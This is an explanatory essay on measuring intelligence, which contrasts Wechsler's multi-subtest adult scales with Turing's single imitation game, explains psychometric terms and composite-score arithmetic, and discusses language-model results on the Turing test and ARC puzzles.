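# Measuring intelligence by many abilities or by one test: Wechsler's scales, the Turing test and AI

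## Two ways to measure intelligence, and the terms needed to compare them

Psychologists usually measure a person's intelligence with a battery, a set of short tests of different abilities, and combine the results into an overall score. David Wechsler, an American clinical psychologist, published the first version of the best-known battery for adults in 1939. Researchers who assess machines have more often chosen one kind of task, such as holding a conversation or recognising pictures, and taken success at it as the sign of intelligence. Alan Turing, a British mathematician, described the best-known test of this kind in 1950. The same system can do very well by one kind of measurement and badly by the other.

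GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI released in early 2025, is a clear case. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants exchange text messages for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, and then say which was the person. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that runs a puzzle competition for AI, published the model's results on two sets of visual puzzles. The solver sees how a few grids of coloured squares change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4.5 solved 10.3% of the older set, where people averaged 64.2%, and none of the newer set, where people averaged 60%. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles require no language or historical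 facts, only basic notions, such as what an object is, that children typically acquire before the age of four.

Someone who had only the conversation results might have called GPT-4.5 as intelligent as a person. With the puzzle results too, they would have called it very uneven and had to decide whether any single number could describe it. Newer models solve most of the same puzzles, so this gap has largely closed, but such mixed results are still hard to interpret.

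### Wechsler's patients and Turing's question

Wechsler (1896–1981) came to testing through the US Army, which examined more than 1.7 million men during the First World War. Recruits who read English took a mostly verbal test, and the others took one with mazes, pictures and symbols. According to a biographical note from Pearson, the publisher of his scales, the work convinced Wechsler that the leading theories of intelligence were too narrow for the people he met. In 1932 he became chief psychologist at Bellevue, a psychiatric hospital in New York, where he had to assess adults. The dominant test, the Stanford-Binet, was an American version of Alfred Binet's scale for French schoolchildren, and it gave one score. Wechsler set out his alternative in *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (1939), the first attempt at a scale for adults.

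Very little in Wechsler's scale was new. According to *Assessing Adolescent and Adult Intelligence* (Kaufman and Lichtenberger, 2006), he took his verbal tasks largely from Binet and his nonverbal ones from the Army. His innovation was to give both kinds to everybody and count them equally. Many colleagues thought this a waste of time, since an examiner can ask ten or fifteen verbal questions in the two or three minutes that one block puzzle takes. But the extra time was useful to clinicians, because a patient who reasons well in words and poorly with blocks may have a problem that a total score would hide. Wechsler held that intelligence is one overall capacity with distinguishable parts, and he wanted his test to show those parts. Canivez (2010), in *Review of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale–Fourth Edition*, described the scale as the most frequently administered intelligence test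 for older adolescents and adults.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from the question of whether machines can think, not from a need to assess patients or compare people's abilities. Turing thought that answering this question by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator questions a machine and a person in writing and tries to tell them apart. Written questions exclude appearance, voice and strength but can cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Turing's sample exchange includes a request for a sonnet, an addition and a chess problem.

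Turing also wanted to change minds. According to an introduction to the paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)*, his friend the logician Robin Gandy thought he wrote it more as propaganda than as a deep contribution to philosophy. RPI's *The Turing Test*, a set of lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, casts doubt on whether he meant to propose a test at all, noting that the word "game" occurs 37 times in the paper and "test" only four. That probably overstates the case, because Turing did call his game a "proposed criterion". But his wish to persuade explains the game's form, since he needed one demonstration that a sceptic would find hard to dismiss, whereas a clinician needs detail about how people differ.

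### Three questions that need separate answers

Arguments about the two approaches tend to treat three questions as one: whether intelligence consists of several abilities, whether measuring it takes several tests, and whether it is acceptable to report the results as a single number. The first is a question about minds, the second depends on how well each test works, and the third depends partly on how people intend to use the result.

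In ordinary measurement, the number of things measured, the number of tests and the number of results reported can all differ. A rock has one age, but geologists may date it by several methods, because each can go wrong differently, and then publish one figure. Driving requires eyesight, judgement and control, yet an examiner can observe all of these during one drive and record a pass or a fail. A medical check-up includes separate tests of hearing and blood pressure, and doctors don't average the results, because good hearing doesn't make up for high blood pressure. Decathlon officials do add up the points from ten events, because the competition needs a winner.

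Wechsler's battery resembles the decathlon, except that the clinician also keeps and uses the separate results. Turing's game is closer to the driving test. It assumes that one open-ended conversation can draw on many abilities at once, so it doesn't require intelligence to be a single ability. A person can therefore agree with Wechsler that intelligence involves many abilities and with Turing that one test can be enough to detect it. Evidence for many separate abilities does not by itself refute a single test. Nor does the success of one overall score among people show that any one task would have produced the same score.

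Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes AI tests that rely on one task from those that add up scores from many, as in the judging of all-around athletes. Wang also explains why a total score needs justification. A system that beats another at both vocabulary and puzzles ranks higher however the two tasks are weighted, but if each system wins at one task, ranking them requires deciding how much each task counts. Decathlon officials have an agreed points table for this. Intelligence has no natural unit that would supply one, so whoever computes the total must choose and defend the weights.

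### The vocabulary of testing

A subtest is a short test of one kind of task. In Wechsler's Vocabulary subtest, the person explains what words mean; in Digit Span, they repeat strings of digits; in Matrix Reasoning, they pick the picture that completes a pattern. A battery is a set of subtests that together cover several abilities. The separate ability scores form a profile, and a composite score is a number computed from several of them. A single test uses one kind of task, however many questions it contains.

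If someone explains 31 out of 40 words correctly, we can't interpret that score without knowing how other people do. Test makers therefore use norms, which are the scores of a sample of people who represent the population. Lewis Terman, who created the Stanford-Binet, based its adult categories in 1916 on 30 businessmen and 32 high school students. Wechsler and a small team used a better sample, which reflected the range of social backgrounds but came only from Brooklyn. Norms also go out of date. Kaufman and Lichtenberger note that by the 1970s the average American child of four and a half could pass the Stanford-Binet tasks meant for five-year-olds, so an ordinary child could look advanced. AI changes much faster than children do. Wang suggests that a machine's "IQ" could be the percentage of comparable systems that it outperforms, and accepts that such a figure would hold only for a time.

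To place a score among the norms, one needs to know how widely scores spread, which the standard deviation measures. If five bus journeys take 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 minutes, their mean is 20 minutes. The distances from the mean are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, the average of their squares is 8, and the square root of 8 gives a standard deviation of about 2.8 minutes. A bus with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 minutes would be much harder to plan around.

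The Wechsler scales set the population mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 for their main composite scores. Subtracting 100 from a score and dividing by 15 gives its distance from the mean in standard deviations. A percentile expresses the same position as the percentage of people who score lower. Test makers design the scores to approximately follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and the conversion below assumes that they follow it exactly.

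| Score | Standard deviations from the mean | People scoring lower, out of 1,000 | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −2 | 23 | 2nd |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 50th |
| 115 | +1 | 841 | 84th |
| 130 | +2 | 977 | 98th |

The same gain in score can produce different gains in percentile. Moving from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34 people in every hundred, while moving from 115 to 130 takes them past only 14 more. Wechsler subtests use a smaller scale, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, but their scores convert to percentiles in the same way. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), which applied the scale to language models, pairs a subtest score of 13 with the 84th percentile and a score of 8 with the 25th. A composite score can also hide an uneven profile. Someone who scores 130 with words and 70 with visual puzzles has a simple average of 100, the same as someone who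 scores 100 on both.

Correlation describes how closely two measurements go together. It is calculated by expressing each person's two results in standard deviations from the mean, multiplying the two figures for each person, and averaging the products. The result is between −1 and +1. Height and shoe size correlate positively, since tall people tend to have large feet, while outdoor temperature and heating bills correlate negatively. A correlation of zero means that high values on one measure do not tend to go with either high or low values on the other. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who pioneered the statistic, tried to test mental ability through reaction time, strength of grip and keenness of sight. Around 1900 other researchers calculated correlations among such measures, found them very low, and largely abandoned his approach, although Kaufman and Lichtenberger consider some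 of the decisive studies badly designed.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms now and 74 a minute later is unreliable. Psychologists often estimate a mental test's reliability by giving it twice and correlating the two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.9 means that about a tenth of the variation in scores between people is due to chance. More questions generally help, because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out. When human judges do the scoring, their consistency also matters. Jones and Bergen ran their experiment with two groups of interrogators. The language model Llama 3.1, playing the same character as GPT-4.5, passed for the human in 45% of games with undergraduates and 65% with paid online participants. The instructions to the model differed slightly between the groups, so the judges may not account for the whole difference.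 Still, testing only one group would have hidden how much the result varied.

A measurement can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. A tape measure gives very consistent readings of head size, for example, but head size is a poor guide to intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality that its makers claim it measures. No single calculation establishes it, so researchers work out what they should observe if the claim were true, and check whether they observe it. The Army psychologists, for instance, expected higher ranks to score better. The top grade went to 7.4% of recruits, 16.1% of corporals, 24.0% of sergeants and 64.4% of majors, a pattern that Kaufman and Lichtenberger count in the tests' favour. The pattern is evidence that the tests measured intelligence, but officers had usually spent longer in school, and a test of schooling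 would have produced much the same results. Researchers would have to compare men of equal education to separate the two explanations.

Finally, every test has a limited range. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to separate the strongest performers, as when a whole class gets full marks in a spelling quiz. The longest strings in the fourth edition's Digit Span have nine digits, which is enough for nearly all people but trivial for a computer. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) found that several AI models scored at the top of the Wechsler memory scale, so they wrote new tasks with strings of up to 1,600 items. A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak and very weak performers all score near zero. This happened with ARC Prize's puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 35% of the older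 set and GPT-4.5 solved 10.3%, but both scored 0.0% on the newer set.

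## Wechsler's view: one capacity made of several abilities

Anyone who assembles a battery of subtests needs some idea of what they measure together, but Wechsler complained that designers of intelligence tests rarely stated theirs. One prominent psychologist, asked what he meant by intelligence, had reportedly replied that it is what intelligence tests measure, which Wechsler thought circular. He wrote that laypeople are entitled to ask how a psychologist knows that a test measures intelligence, and that no answer is possible without some provisional agreement on what to call intelligent behaviour. He therefore began *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* with a definition. *Une étude critique de la théorie de D. Wechsler* (Joly, 1948), an Ottawa master's thesis, reprinted the book's opening chapter from the 1944 edition and examined it almost word by word.

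### The definition, phrase by phrase

Wechsler defined intelligence as a person's "aggregate or global capacity" to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment. He repeated the wording in later editions of his book, as Martín Jorge (2012) notes in *The Bellevue Intelligence Tests (Wechsler, 1939)*. It appears on page 7 of the 1958 edition, retitled *The Measurement and Appraisal of Adult Intelligence*. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Intelligence* misprints the phrase as "aggregate of global capacity", which obscures the fact that Wechsler used "aggregate" and "global" to make two different points.

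Wechsler explained that intelligence is an aggregate because it consists of abilities that are "qualitatively differentiable" though "not entirely independent". Repeating digits and arranging blocks into a pattern are different kinds of operation, and a person can be good at one and poor at the other. Still, people who do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. Wechsler cited a correlation of 0.50 between verbal and practical ability. If that figure is right, people who score 130 on a verbal scale will average about 115 on a practical one. That is well above the population mean of 100, but many people could still have two scores that are far apart.

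Wechsler considered intelligence global because it characterises a person's behaviour as a whole. A good memory for faces may show only when someone meets people, but intelligence, in his view, describes how they act across many situations.

The rest of the definition lists three uses for this capacity. Intelligence tests had traditionally examined one of them, thinking rationally. Including purposeful action makes the definition much wider because, as Martín Jorge points out, a purpose involves wishes, incentives and personality. Dealing effectively with the environment is wider still. The human environment consists largely of other people, and Wechsler wanted to count the capacity to stay out of trouble and work persistently, as well as the ability to define words and see analogies. This emphasis on adaptation was fairly conventional. When the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked 14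 experts in 1921 what intelligence is, their answers varied a great deal, but they agreed that it includes learning from experience and adapting to one's surroundings.

Wechsler still described intelligence this way late in life. In "Intelligence Defined and Undefined" (1975), he argued that tests of information or reasoning are only a means of finding out how well a person understands the world and copes with its challenges.

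### Why he denied that intelligence is the sum of its parts

Wechsler gave three reasons for distinguishing intelligence from the sum of a person's abilities. The first is that results depend on how the abilities combine. A doctor may remember hundreds of diseases and reason well in the abstract, but still fail to connect the right disease with the patient in the room. The second is that intelligent behaviour also depends on drive and incentive, which are not intellectual abilities.

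The third is that more of an ability does not always help. People need a retentive memory to act intelligently, but beyond a certain point a better one does little for their success in life. Wechsler thought the same was true of reasoning, especially specialised reasoning. A mathematician's unusual abilities do not guarantee sensible behaviour elsewhere, and Wechsler expected every reader to know someone brilliant in one field whom they would call below average in general intelligence. He concluded that intellectual ability enters into general intelligence "as a necessary minimum".

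Despite all this, Wechsler's scale adds up scores. He defended this by arguing that we can measure something through its effects without assuming that it is the same thing as those effects. Physicists measured electricity by the heat, chemical changes and magnetic fields it produced, without supposing that it was any of these. Psychologists likewise know intelligence by what it enables people to do, such as drawing correct inferences, understanding words or building bridges. On this view, a total score is an estimate of intelligence, just as a meter reading is an estimate of current.

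He also had to explain why scores on such different tasks can be added. Between the ages of three and ten, each test a child passed on the Stanford-Binet added two months to the result, whether the child had copied a square or defined a word. Wechsler compared this to adding two dogs, three cats and four elephants to get nine animals. The sum makes sense because all of them are animals, and it would not if turnips replaced the cats. He argued that test scores can be added because every task measures general intelligence to some degree.

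The comparison justifies adding the scores, but it doesn't establish how much weight each should get. The total also conflicts with Wechsler's point about memory. If a very good memory adds little to effective behaviour, the last few points for memory should count less than the first few, but a simple sum counts them equally.

### His case against the Stanford-Binet

Wechsler became dissatisfied with existing tests after meeting people whose scores did not match how well they managed in practice. According to Martín Jorge, he met Army recruits who handled everyday life well but scored very low and, later in clinical practice, patients who had acceptable scores but serious difficulties coping with it.

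He partly blamed the choice of questions. The Stanford-Binet relied heavily on language, which was a poor way to assess many of the immigrants he saw in New York. People who had not grown up speaking English often failed a question about the similarity between idleness and laziness because they did not know the word "idleness". Wechsler's replacement used pairs of familiar words, so that a wrong answer was more likely to reflect poor reasoning. His arithmetic problems were about everyday purchases, such as how much sugar a dollar buys when seven pounds cost 25 cents.

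Wechsler also saw problems with testing adults, and the blog nekomosyakushimo (2019) quotes several of his complaints from the second chapter of the 1944 edition. He wrote that hardly any scale then in use had norms from a large enough sample, with the possible exception of the Army's performance tests. Many questions were unlikely to interest an adult, and tests designed for children put "altogether too much emphasis on speed as compared to accuracy". This last criticism partly applies to Wechsler's own work. He took one subtest, in which the person copies the symbols that stand for a series of digits, from an Army test and cut the time limit from two minutes to a minute and a half.

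Wechsler's most basic objection was to mental age, the unit the Stanford-Binet used for its results. A child has a mental age of eight if they do as well as the average eight-year-old. Dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100 gives the original form of IQ, so a six-year-old with a mental age of eight has an IQ of 133. This works fairly well while ability grows with age, but it breaks down for adults because their scores stop rising. A man of 30 who performs like the average 15-year-old would have an IQ of 50 if an examiner divided by his real age.

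Psychologists avoided that absurd result by treating all adults as about 16, which would give the same man an IQ of 94. But when the Army tested large numbers of men, their average mental age was lower than expected. Some psychologists then proposed dividing by 14 or 15 instead, and dividing by 14 raises the man's IQ to 107. Others proposed keeping 16 and accepting that the average adult has an IQ of 88, roughly what a mental age of 14 gives. So a person's standing relative to the average depended on a convention that the experts could not agree on. Wechsler solved this by comparing adults with others of their own age.

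He also had a theoretical objection to mental age. A child of 12 and an adult of 30 may both have a mental age of 12, but Wechsler denied that this makes their intelligence the same. He believed that tests measure a much larger part of a child's capacities than of an adult's, so that equal scores represent different proportions of their total capacities. He admitted he could not say how large the difference was.

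Wechsler's own scale had five verbal subtests and five performance subtests, with Vocabulary as a supplement. The performance subtests included tasks such as putting the panels of a comic strip in order, completing a jigsaw and copying a pattern with blocks. Examiners could give the verbal half alone to people who were blind or paralysed, and the performance half alone to people who could not read or were foreign. Wechsler included the performance tasks partly to be fair to immigrants. He also thought that verbal and abstract tests alone give an incomplete picture of a person's capacity for "effective adjustment and achievement", and he hoped that practical tasks would bring out qualities such as persistence.

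Wechsler borrowed most of his tasks, so some of his criticisms apply to his own scale. In the 1939 edition he listed the kinds of task that made laypeople sceptical of intelligence tests. They included defining unusual words, repeating long series of numbers and fitting shapes together, and his scale contained versions of all three.

### Between Spearman, Thorndike and Thurstone

By the 1930s psychologists disagreed sharply about how abilities are related. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist with whom Wechsler had studied in London in 1919, had proposed in 1904 that performance on any mental test depends on two factors. One is a general factor, g, common to all tests, and the other is specific to the test. Wechsler considered this one of the great discoveries of psychology. He wrote that without g the measurement of mental abilities "loses its basic prop", since the general factor justified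 adding up scores on such different tasks.

Wechsler disagreed with Spearman about what g implies for test design. Suppose that g accounts for half of the variation in scores on each test, and a factor specific to that test accounts for the other half. When an examiner adds up the scores from *n* such tests, g accumulates because it affects all of them, while the specific factors partly cancel because they are unrelated. The share of variation due to g rises to *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 91% for ten tests. A long enough scale of this kind would therefore measure almost nothing but g. Spearman counted that as success, but Wechsler thought that such a scale would be a poor measure of general intelligence because it would leave out abilities that people need for effective behaviour.

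The same arithmetic applies to Wechsler's total, however. An ability that affected only one of his ten subtests would barely affect the total. Abilities other than g can substantially affect it only if several subtests depend on them, so Wechsler needed evidence of abilities broader than a single test but narrower than g.

Other psychologists had argued for such abilities. Edward Thorndike divided intelligence into abstract intelligence for dealing with symbols, practical intelligence for dealing with objects, and social intelligence for dealing with people. Wechsler liked this scheme because it takes account of what people can do as well as which mental process they use. He also credited Thorndike with the idea that measuring intelligence means judging the number, quality and speed of a person's mental products. L. L. Thurstone had developed new methods of factor analysis, which looks for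 a small number of factors that could explain the correlations among many tests. He used his methods to argue for several primary abilities instead of one general factor.

Wechsler drew evidence from a 1935 monograph, *Intelligence, Concrete and Abstract*, in which W. P. Alexander tested Spearman's theory against the view that abilities are separate and independent. Wechsler reported that only one factor was common to all the tests, as Spearman had maintained, but that it could not explain all the correlations. The verbal tests shared a further factor, and so did the practical tests. The two groups were also related, with a correlation of 0.50. Verbal and practical ability were therefore too broad to be specific factors in Spearman's sense and too closely related to be independent.

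This middle position suited a scale with verbal and performance halves and an overall total, but Wechsler was less successful in turning it into a consistent theory. Joly observes that he sometimes equated Spearman's specific factors with non-intellectual qualities such as drive. This leaves no clear place for verbal ability, which is plainly intellectual yet distinct from g. The criticism is fair, although it affects Wechsler's explanation of the factors more than the finding that the abilities are partly separate.

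In the 1958 edition Wechsler called himself a reformed Spearmanite. He divided his scale into verbal and performance areas, but he never opposed calculating a single score. His definition of intelligence included the word "global", and the 1939 scale produced an overall IQ as well as separate verbal and performance IQs. His description of himself is more accurate than those in some reference works, such as New World Encyclopedia's *David Wechsler*, which presents him as rejecting Spearman's concept of global intelligence and dividing it into verbal and performance areas.

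Alic reports in *Wechsler, David*, a short biography, that Wechsler considered his tests useful only in combination with other clinical evidence. When a person's score conflicted with their social and working history, Wechsler held that the history was the better guide to their intelligence.

Later theories of separate abilities moved some way towards the same compromise. *Intelligence and Intelligence Testing*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the proponents of most of these theories had to recognise that the abilities were correlated. They then described this correlation with a "second-order factor", which is general intelligence under another name and offers a justification for a single score.

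### Drive, persistence and what the scale leaves out

Wechsler learned from his clinical work that people with the same score can differ greatly in how they live. He described two children with an IQ of 75, only one of whom was clearly unable to manage. The distinction could have serious consequences, because some American states used a score below 70 as grounds for placing a person in an institution. For Wechsler, mental deficiency meant both lacking intellectual ability and being unable to apply what ability one has to the situations of life.

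Wechsler called the missing ingredients non-intellective factors. They include interest in a task, persistence and the desire to succeed. His statistical evidence for them also came from Alexander, who had found that g, verbal ability and practical ability left a considerable part of the variation in test scores unexplained. Alexander attributed the remainder to two further factors, which he labelled X and Z and linked to temperament. This evidence was fairly weak, because Alexander had not measured persistence or interest directly and was interpreting the unexplained variation.

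In a 1940 paper, Wechsler estimated that intelligence tests explain between 50% and 70% of intelligent behaviour, and he attributed the rest to non-intellective factors. These figures can only be rough, since he had no separate measure of overall intelligent behaviour to compare the scores with. He developed the idea in "Cognitive, Conative and Non-Intellective Intelligence" (1950), arguing that general intelligence is an expression of the whole personality. "Conative" refers to striving and will.

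Most test authors regarded factors such as drive and persistence as a nuisance and tried to eliminate their influence. Wechsler believed that the more they succeeded, the worse their tests became as measures of general intelligence. He wanted tests in which these factors were clearly present and could be assessed objectively, and offered his performance subtests as a first attempt. But those subtests do not yield a score for persistence. If one person gives up on a block pattern and another works until time runs out, both may get the same low mark. An attentive examiner will notice the difference, and Wechsler urged examiners to record how people approached a task and reacted to failure. These notes go into the clinician's report but do not affect the IQ.

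To see how large the gap is between Wechsler's definition and his scale, Martín Jorge compared his subtests with the Vineland Social Maturity Scale, which the American psychologist Edgar Doll published in 1935. Doll's examiners interviewed someone who knew the person well, instead of testing the person, and asked what he or she actually did in areas such as dressing, getting about, working and taking responsibility for others. Wechsler's scale covered little of this apart from some common-sense questions and everyday arithmetic problems. Martín Jorge concludes that it was closer to other intelligence tests than to a measure of adaptation, although it paid more attention to everyday life than earlier tests had. An informant may be biased, however, and a test shows only what someone can do in an artificial situation.

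Wechsler acknowledged that no existing test could measure all of intelligence, but he wrote that a scale need only measure "sufficient portions" of it to serve as a fairly reliable index of the whole.

### Two objections to the definition

The psychologist Eric Turkheimer objects to the word "capacity". In Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, he compares it to the capacity of a car boot, which is how much luggage it could hold, however much is in it now. An IQ test measures how well a person performs now, but calling the result a capacity suggests that the examiner has also discovered how well the person could ever perform. Turkheimer says he is still looking for a good example of a tester who showed that someone functioning poorly had the potential to do much better.

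Wechsler had anticipated part of this. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) he wrote that "capacity" had become, for practical purposes, a synonym for "ability" in psychology. Read that way, his definition concerns what people can do now, and Turkheimer largely agrees that IQ measures this. He complains that the word has led people to read more into a score. Wechsler's later writing partly supports Turkheimer, because the 1944 chapter treats global capacity as something larger than any test can measure. But the chapter's examples of what tests miss, such as working persistently and keeping out of trouble, are things people already do or fail to do, rather than hidden potential.

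Joly raises a different objection, that intelligence defined this broadly can't be measured. If it covers everything that helps a person deal with the world, no set of subtests could be complete. Wechsler could also explain away any mismatch between a person's score and how they manage in life with non-intellective factors. He insisted that these factors should be measured, but Joly notes that he never described how to measure them.

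The best reply is that Wechsler's definition doesn't need to be testable, because it states what he wanted to know about a person. His claim that ten subtests provide a fairly reliable index of this does need to be testable, and it can be checked, at least in part, by comparing scores with other evidence. While choosing his subtests, Wechsler correlated candidate tests with established ones and with the opinions of teachers, Army officers and business executives. He then spent two years trying out questions on groups whose level of intelligence he took to be known. These checks could have exposed a bad subtest, but they were less suited to showing whether the scale measured adaptation to life, since teachers mostly see people in classrooms and Wechsler had found the established tests too narrow.

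## How a Wechsler scale turns many subtests into one score

Wechsler's claim that a handful of subtests can serve as an index of intelligence depends partly on how an examiner combines their scores. Psychologists still add up the scores, much as he did, but they have changed which subtests count toward the total and what they report beside it.

### From raw scores to IQ

The examiner gives each subtest separately and counts the points to get a raw score. Raw scores on different subtests aren't comparable. In Pearson's sample *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024), a 70-year-old woman earns 62 points on one subtest and 10 on another, and both are ordinary results for her age.

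The examiner therefore uses a table for the person's age group to convert each raw score to a scaled score, on the scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. To make these tables for the fourth edition, the publisher tested 2,200 people aged 16 and over in 13 age groups, as Taub and Benson (2013) describe in *Matters of Consequence*, a study of IQ scores in court cases.

Comparing people with others their own age makes a large difference on some subtests. The woman in the sample report scored 30 points on Symbol Search, a timed task of spotting symbols. This gives her a scaled score of 12, better than 75% of people her age, but she would get only 8 if the examiner compared her with adults aged 20 to 34. On Vocabulary, the younger comparison group would raise her score slightly, from 15 to 16. A person's IQ can therefore stay the same for decades while they become slower and learn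 more words.

The remaining steps are to add up the scaled scores and look up the total in another table. Seven subtests count towards the woman's Full Scale IQ, and her scaled scores on them are 14, 15, 11, 12, 10, 9 and 11. They add up to 82, which corresponds to an IQ of 111. Index scores are calculated in the same way from fewer subtests. Her 14 for Similarities and 15 for Vocabulary add up to 29, which gives a Verbal Comprehension Index of 124. Her other index scores are 103, 105, 97 and 108.

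Sometimes a person can't take one of the subtests. Someone with a broken wrist can't arrange blocks, for example. Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues*, a set of answers for practitioners, allows the examiner to replace one subtest in the Full Scale IQ with another that measures a similar ability, but not if the only purpose is to change the result.

### What the WAIS-IV and WAIS-5 include

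Wechsler's adult scales reported separate verbal and performance IQs for more than 60 years. The third edition, in 1997, added four index scores, but these were not used to calculate the overall IQ. The fourth edition, the WAIS-IV of 2008, dropped the verbal and performance IQs and grouped its ten core subtests into four indexes.

The Verbal Comprehension Index has three subtests, in which the person says how two things are alike (Similarities), explains words (Vocabulary) and answers general knowledge questions (Information). The Perceptual Reasoning Index also has three, in which the person copies a pattern with coloured blocks (Block Design), completes a pattern of pictures (Matrix Reasoning) and picks the pieces that would form a given shape (Visual Puzzles). For the Working Memory Index, the person repeats and reorders digits (Digit Span) and solves spoken arithmetic problems without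 paper (Arithmetic). For the Processing Speed Index, they search rows of symbols for a match (Symbol Search) and copy the symbols that stand for digits (Coding).

The WAIS-5, published in 2024, has five main indexes because its designers split Perceptual Reasoning into Visual Spatial and Fluid Reasoning. Fluid reasoning means solving unfamiliar problems without relying on acquired knowledge. The table shows which index each main subtest belongs to.

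| Ability | WAIS-IV: all count towards the IQ | WAIS-5: count towards the IQ | WAIS-5: count towards an index only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Similarities, Vocabulary, Information | Similarities, Vocabulary | none |
| Visual spatial ability | Block Design, Visual Puzzles | Block Design | Visual Puzzles |
| Fluid reasoning | Matrix Reasoning | Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights | none |
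| Working memory | Digit Span, Arithmetic | Digit Sequencing | Running Digits |
| Processing speed | Coding, Symbol Search | Coding | Symbol Search |

In Figure Weights, the person chooses the shapes that would balance a pair of scales. In Digit Sequencing, which was part of Digit Span in the fourth edition, they put digits in ascending order. Running Digits, which is new, tests how well they can update their memory of a list as more digits arrive. Information and Arithmetic are now optional.

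The WAIS-5 calculates the Full Scale IQ from seven subtests, down from ten in the fourth edition. According to Pearson's *WAIS–IV vs. WAIS-5*, an examiner can obtain it in 45 minutes, whereas the fourth edition's core subtests took 70.

Pearson explains that using two subtests from each of the five indexes would have given too little weight to verbal knowledge and fluid reasoning. It also found that the seven-subtest version correlates more closely with general intelligence, better predicts outcomes such as school achievement, and produces the smallest differences between racial and ethnic groups. Some of these reasons concern how people will use the score, and a mix of tasks chosen to predict school achievement may not be the best sample of what Wechsler meant by intelligence.

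Each subtest counts equally in the sum, so the choice of subtests determines how much each ability counts. Working memory and processing speed accounted for four of the ten subtests in the WAIS-IV (40%), but account for only two of the seven in the WAIS-5 (29%). A person who reasons well but works slowly will therefore tend to score higher on the newer scale, even with the same abilities.

### Why the total is more extreme than the average

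The woman's seven scaled scores average 11.7, which is equivalent to 109 on the IQ scale, but her Full Scale IQ is 111. The Full Scale IQ is correct, and the difference is larger for people whose scores are further from the mean. Such differences worry examiners, some of whom suspect a fault in the scoring software, according to *Why Are WJ IV Cluster Scores More Extreme Than the Average* (Schneider, 2016), a guide for users of another battery, the Woodcock-Johnson.

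Suppose that a battery has *k* subtests that count equally, and that the average correlation between two of them is *r*. A *z* score is a score expressed in standard deviations from the mean. The composite, in the same unit, is:

*z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₖ) / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*)

The numerator is the sum of the person's scores, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that sum in the whole population. The formula follows from a general rule in *Composite Scores*, a chapter of the online textbook Individual Psychometrics. Under this rule, the variance of a sum (its standard deviation squared) adds up the variance of every subtest and the covariance of every pair, with each pair counted twice. With *z* scores, each of the *k* variances is 1 and the *k*(*k* − 1) covariances average *r*.

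For example, if ten subtests have an average correlation of 0.45 and a person scores one standard deviation above the mean on every one, the person's *z* scores sum to 10. The variance of the sum is 10 + 90 × 0.45 = 50.5, so its standard deviation is about 7.11. Dividing 10 by 7.11 gives 1.41, so the person's IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.41, or about 121. Averaging the ten scores would give 115.

The IQ is higher because it shows how unusual the person's total is, and doing this well on every subtest is rarer than doing this well on one. About 16 people in 100 would beat this person on any given subtest, but only about 8 in 100 would have a higher total, because most people who do better on some subtests do worse on others. The IQ would be 115 if the subtests correlated perfectly, since each person would then rank the same on all of them, and 147 if they did not correlate at all.

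Schneider shows the same thing with two vocabulary tests. Children who score 70 on one average 78 on the other, so scoring 70 on both is rarer than scoring 70 on one, and a child with two scores of 70 gets a composite of about 67 or 68. He also points out that an athlete who comes second in all ten events of a decathlon will probably win it.

With seven subtests and an assumed average correlation of 0.5, the formula gives the woman in the sample report an IQ of 111, which matches her actual score. Using all ten main WAIS-5 subtests would give about 109, so leaving out three made little difference in her case.

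The effect matters most when an institution uses a cut-off. In the illustrative battery, a person whose score on every subtest is equivalent to an IQ of 75 would have a composite of about 65. If a school or court requires a score of 70 or below, this person would meet the requirement, but averaging the subtests would give 75 and wrongly exclude them.

### How adding subtests reduces error

Combining subtests also makes the result more reliable. Suppose each of the ten subtests in the illustration has a reliability of 0.80, so 20% of the variance in its scores is due to chance. Chance errors on different subtests are unrelated, so they partly cancel out. Together they contribute 10 × 0.20 = 2 units to the total variance of 50.5, or about 4%. The composite therefore has a reliability of about 0.96.

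Psychologists use a test's reliability to calculate its standard error of measurement, which is how much a person's score would typically vary by chance if they could take the test many times without learning from it. The standard error equals the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability. On the IQ scale, this is 15 × √0.20 = 6.7 points for a single subtest and 3.0 points for the composite. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, which is about 13 points for the subtest and about 6 for the composite.

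The published values in the table below are close to these. The WAIS-5 figures come from the sample report. The WAIS-IV figures are averages across all ages from *The What, When, and How of the Wechsler General Ability Index*, a set of publisher's slides by Zhu, Raiford and Coalson.

| Score | Reliability | Standard error, in IQ points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative subtest | 0.80 | 6.7 | ±13 |
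| Similarities, WAIS-5 | 0.80 | 6.7 | ±13 |
| Processing Speed Index, WAIS-IV | 0.90 | 4.8 | ±9 |
| Verbal Comprehension Index, WAIS-IV | 0.96 | 2.9 | ±6 |
| Illustrative composite of ten subtests | 0.96 | 3.0 | ±6 |
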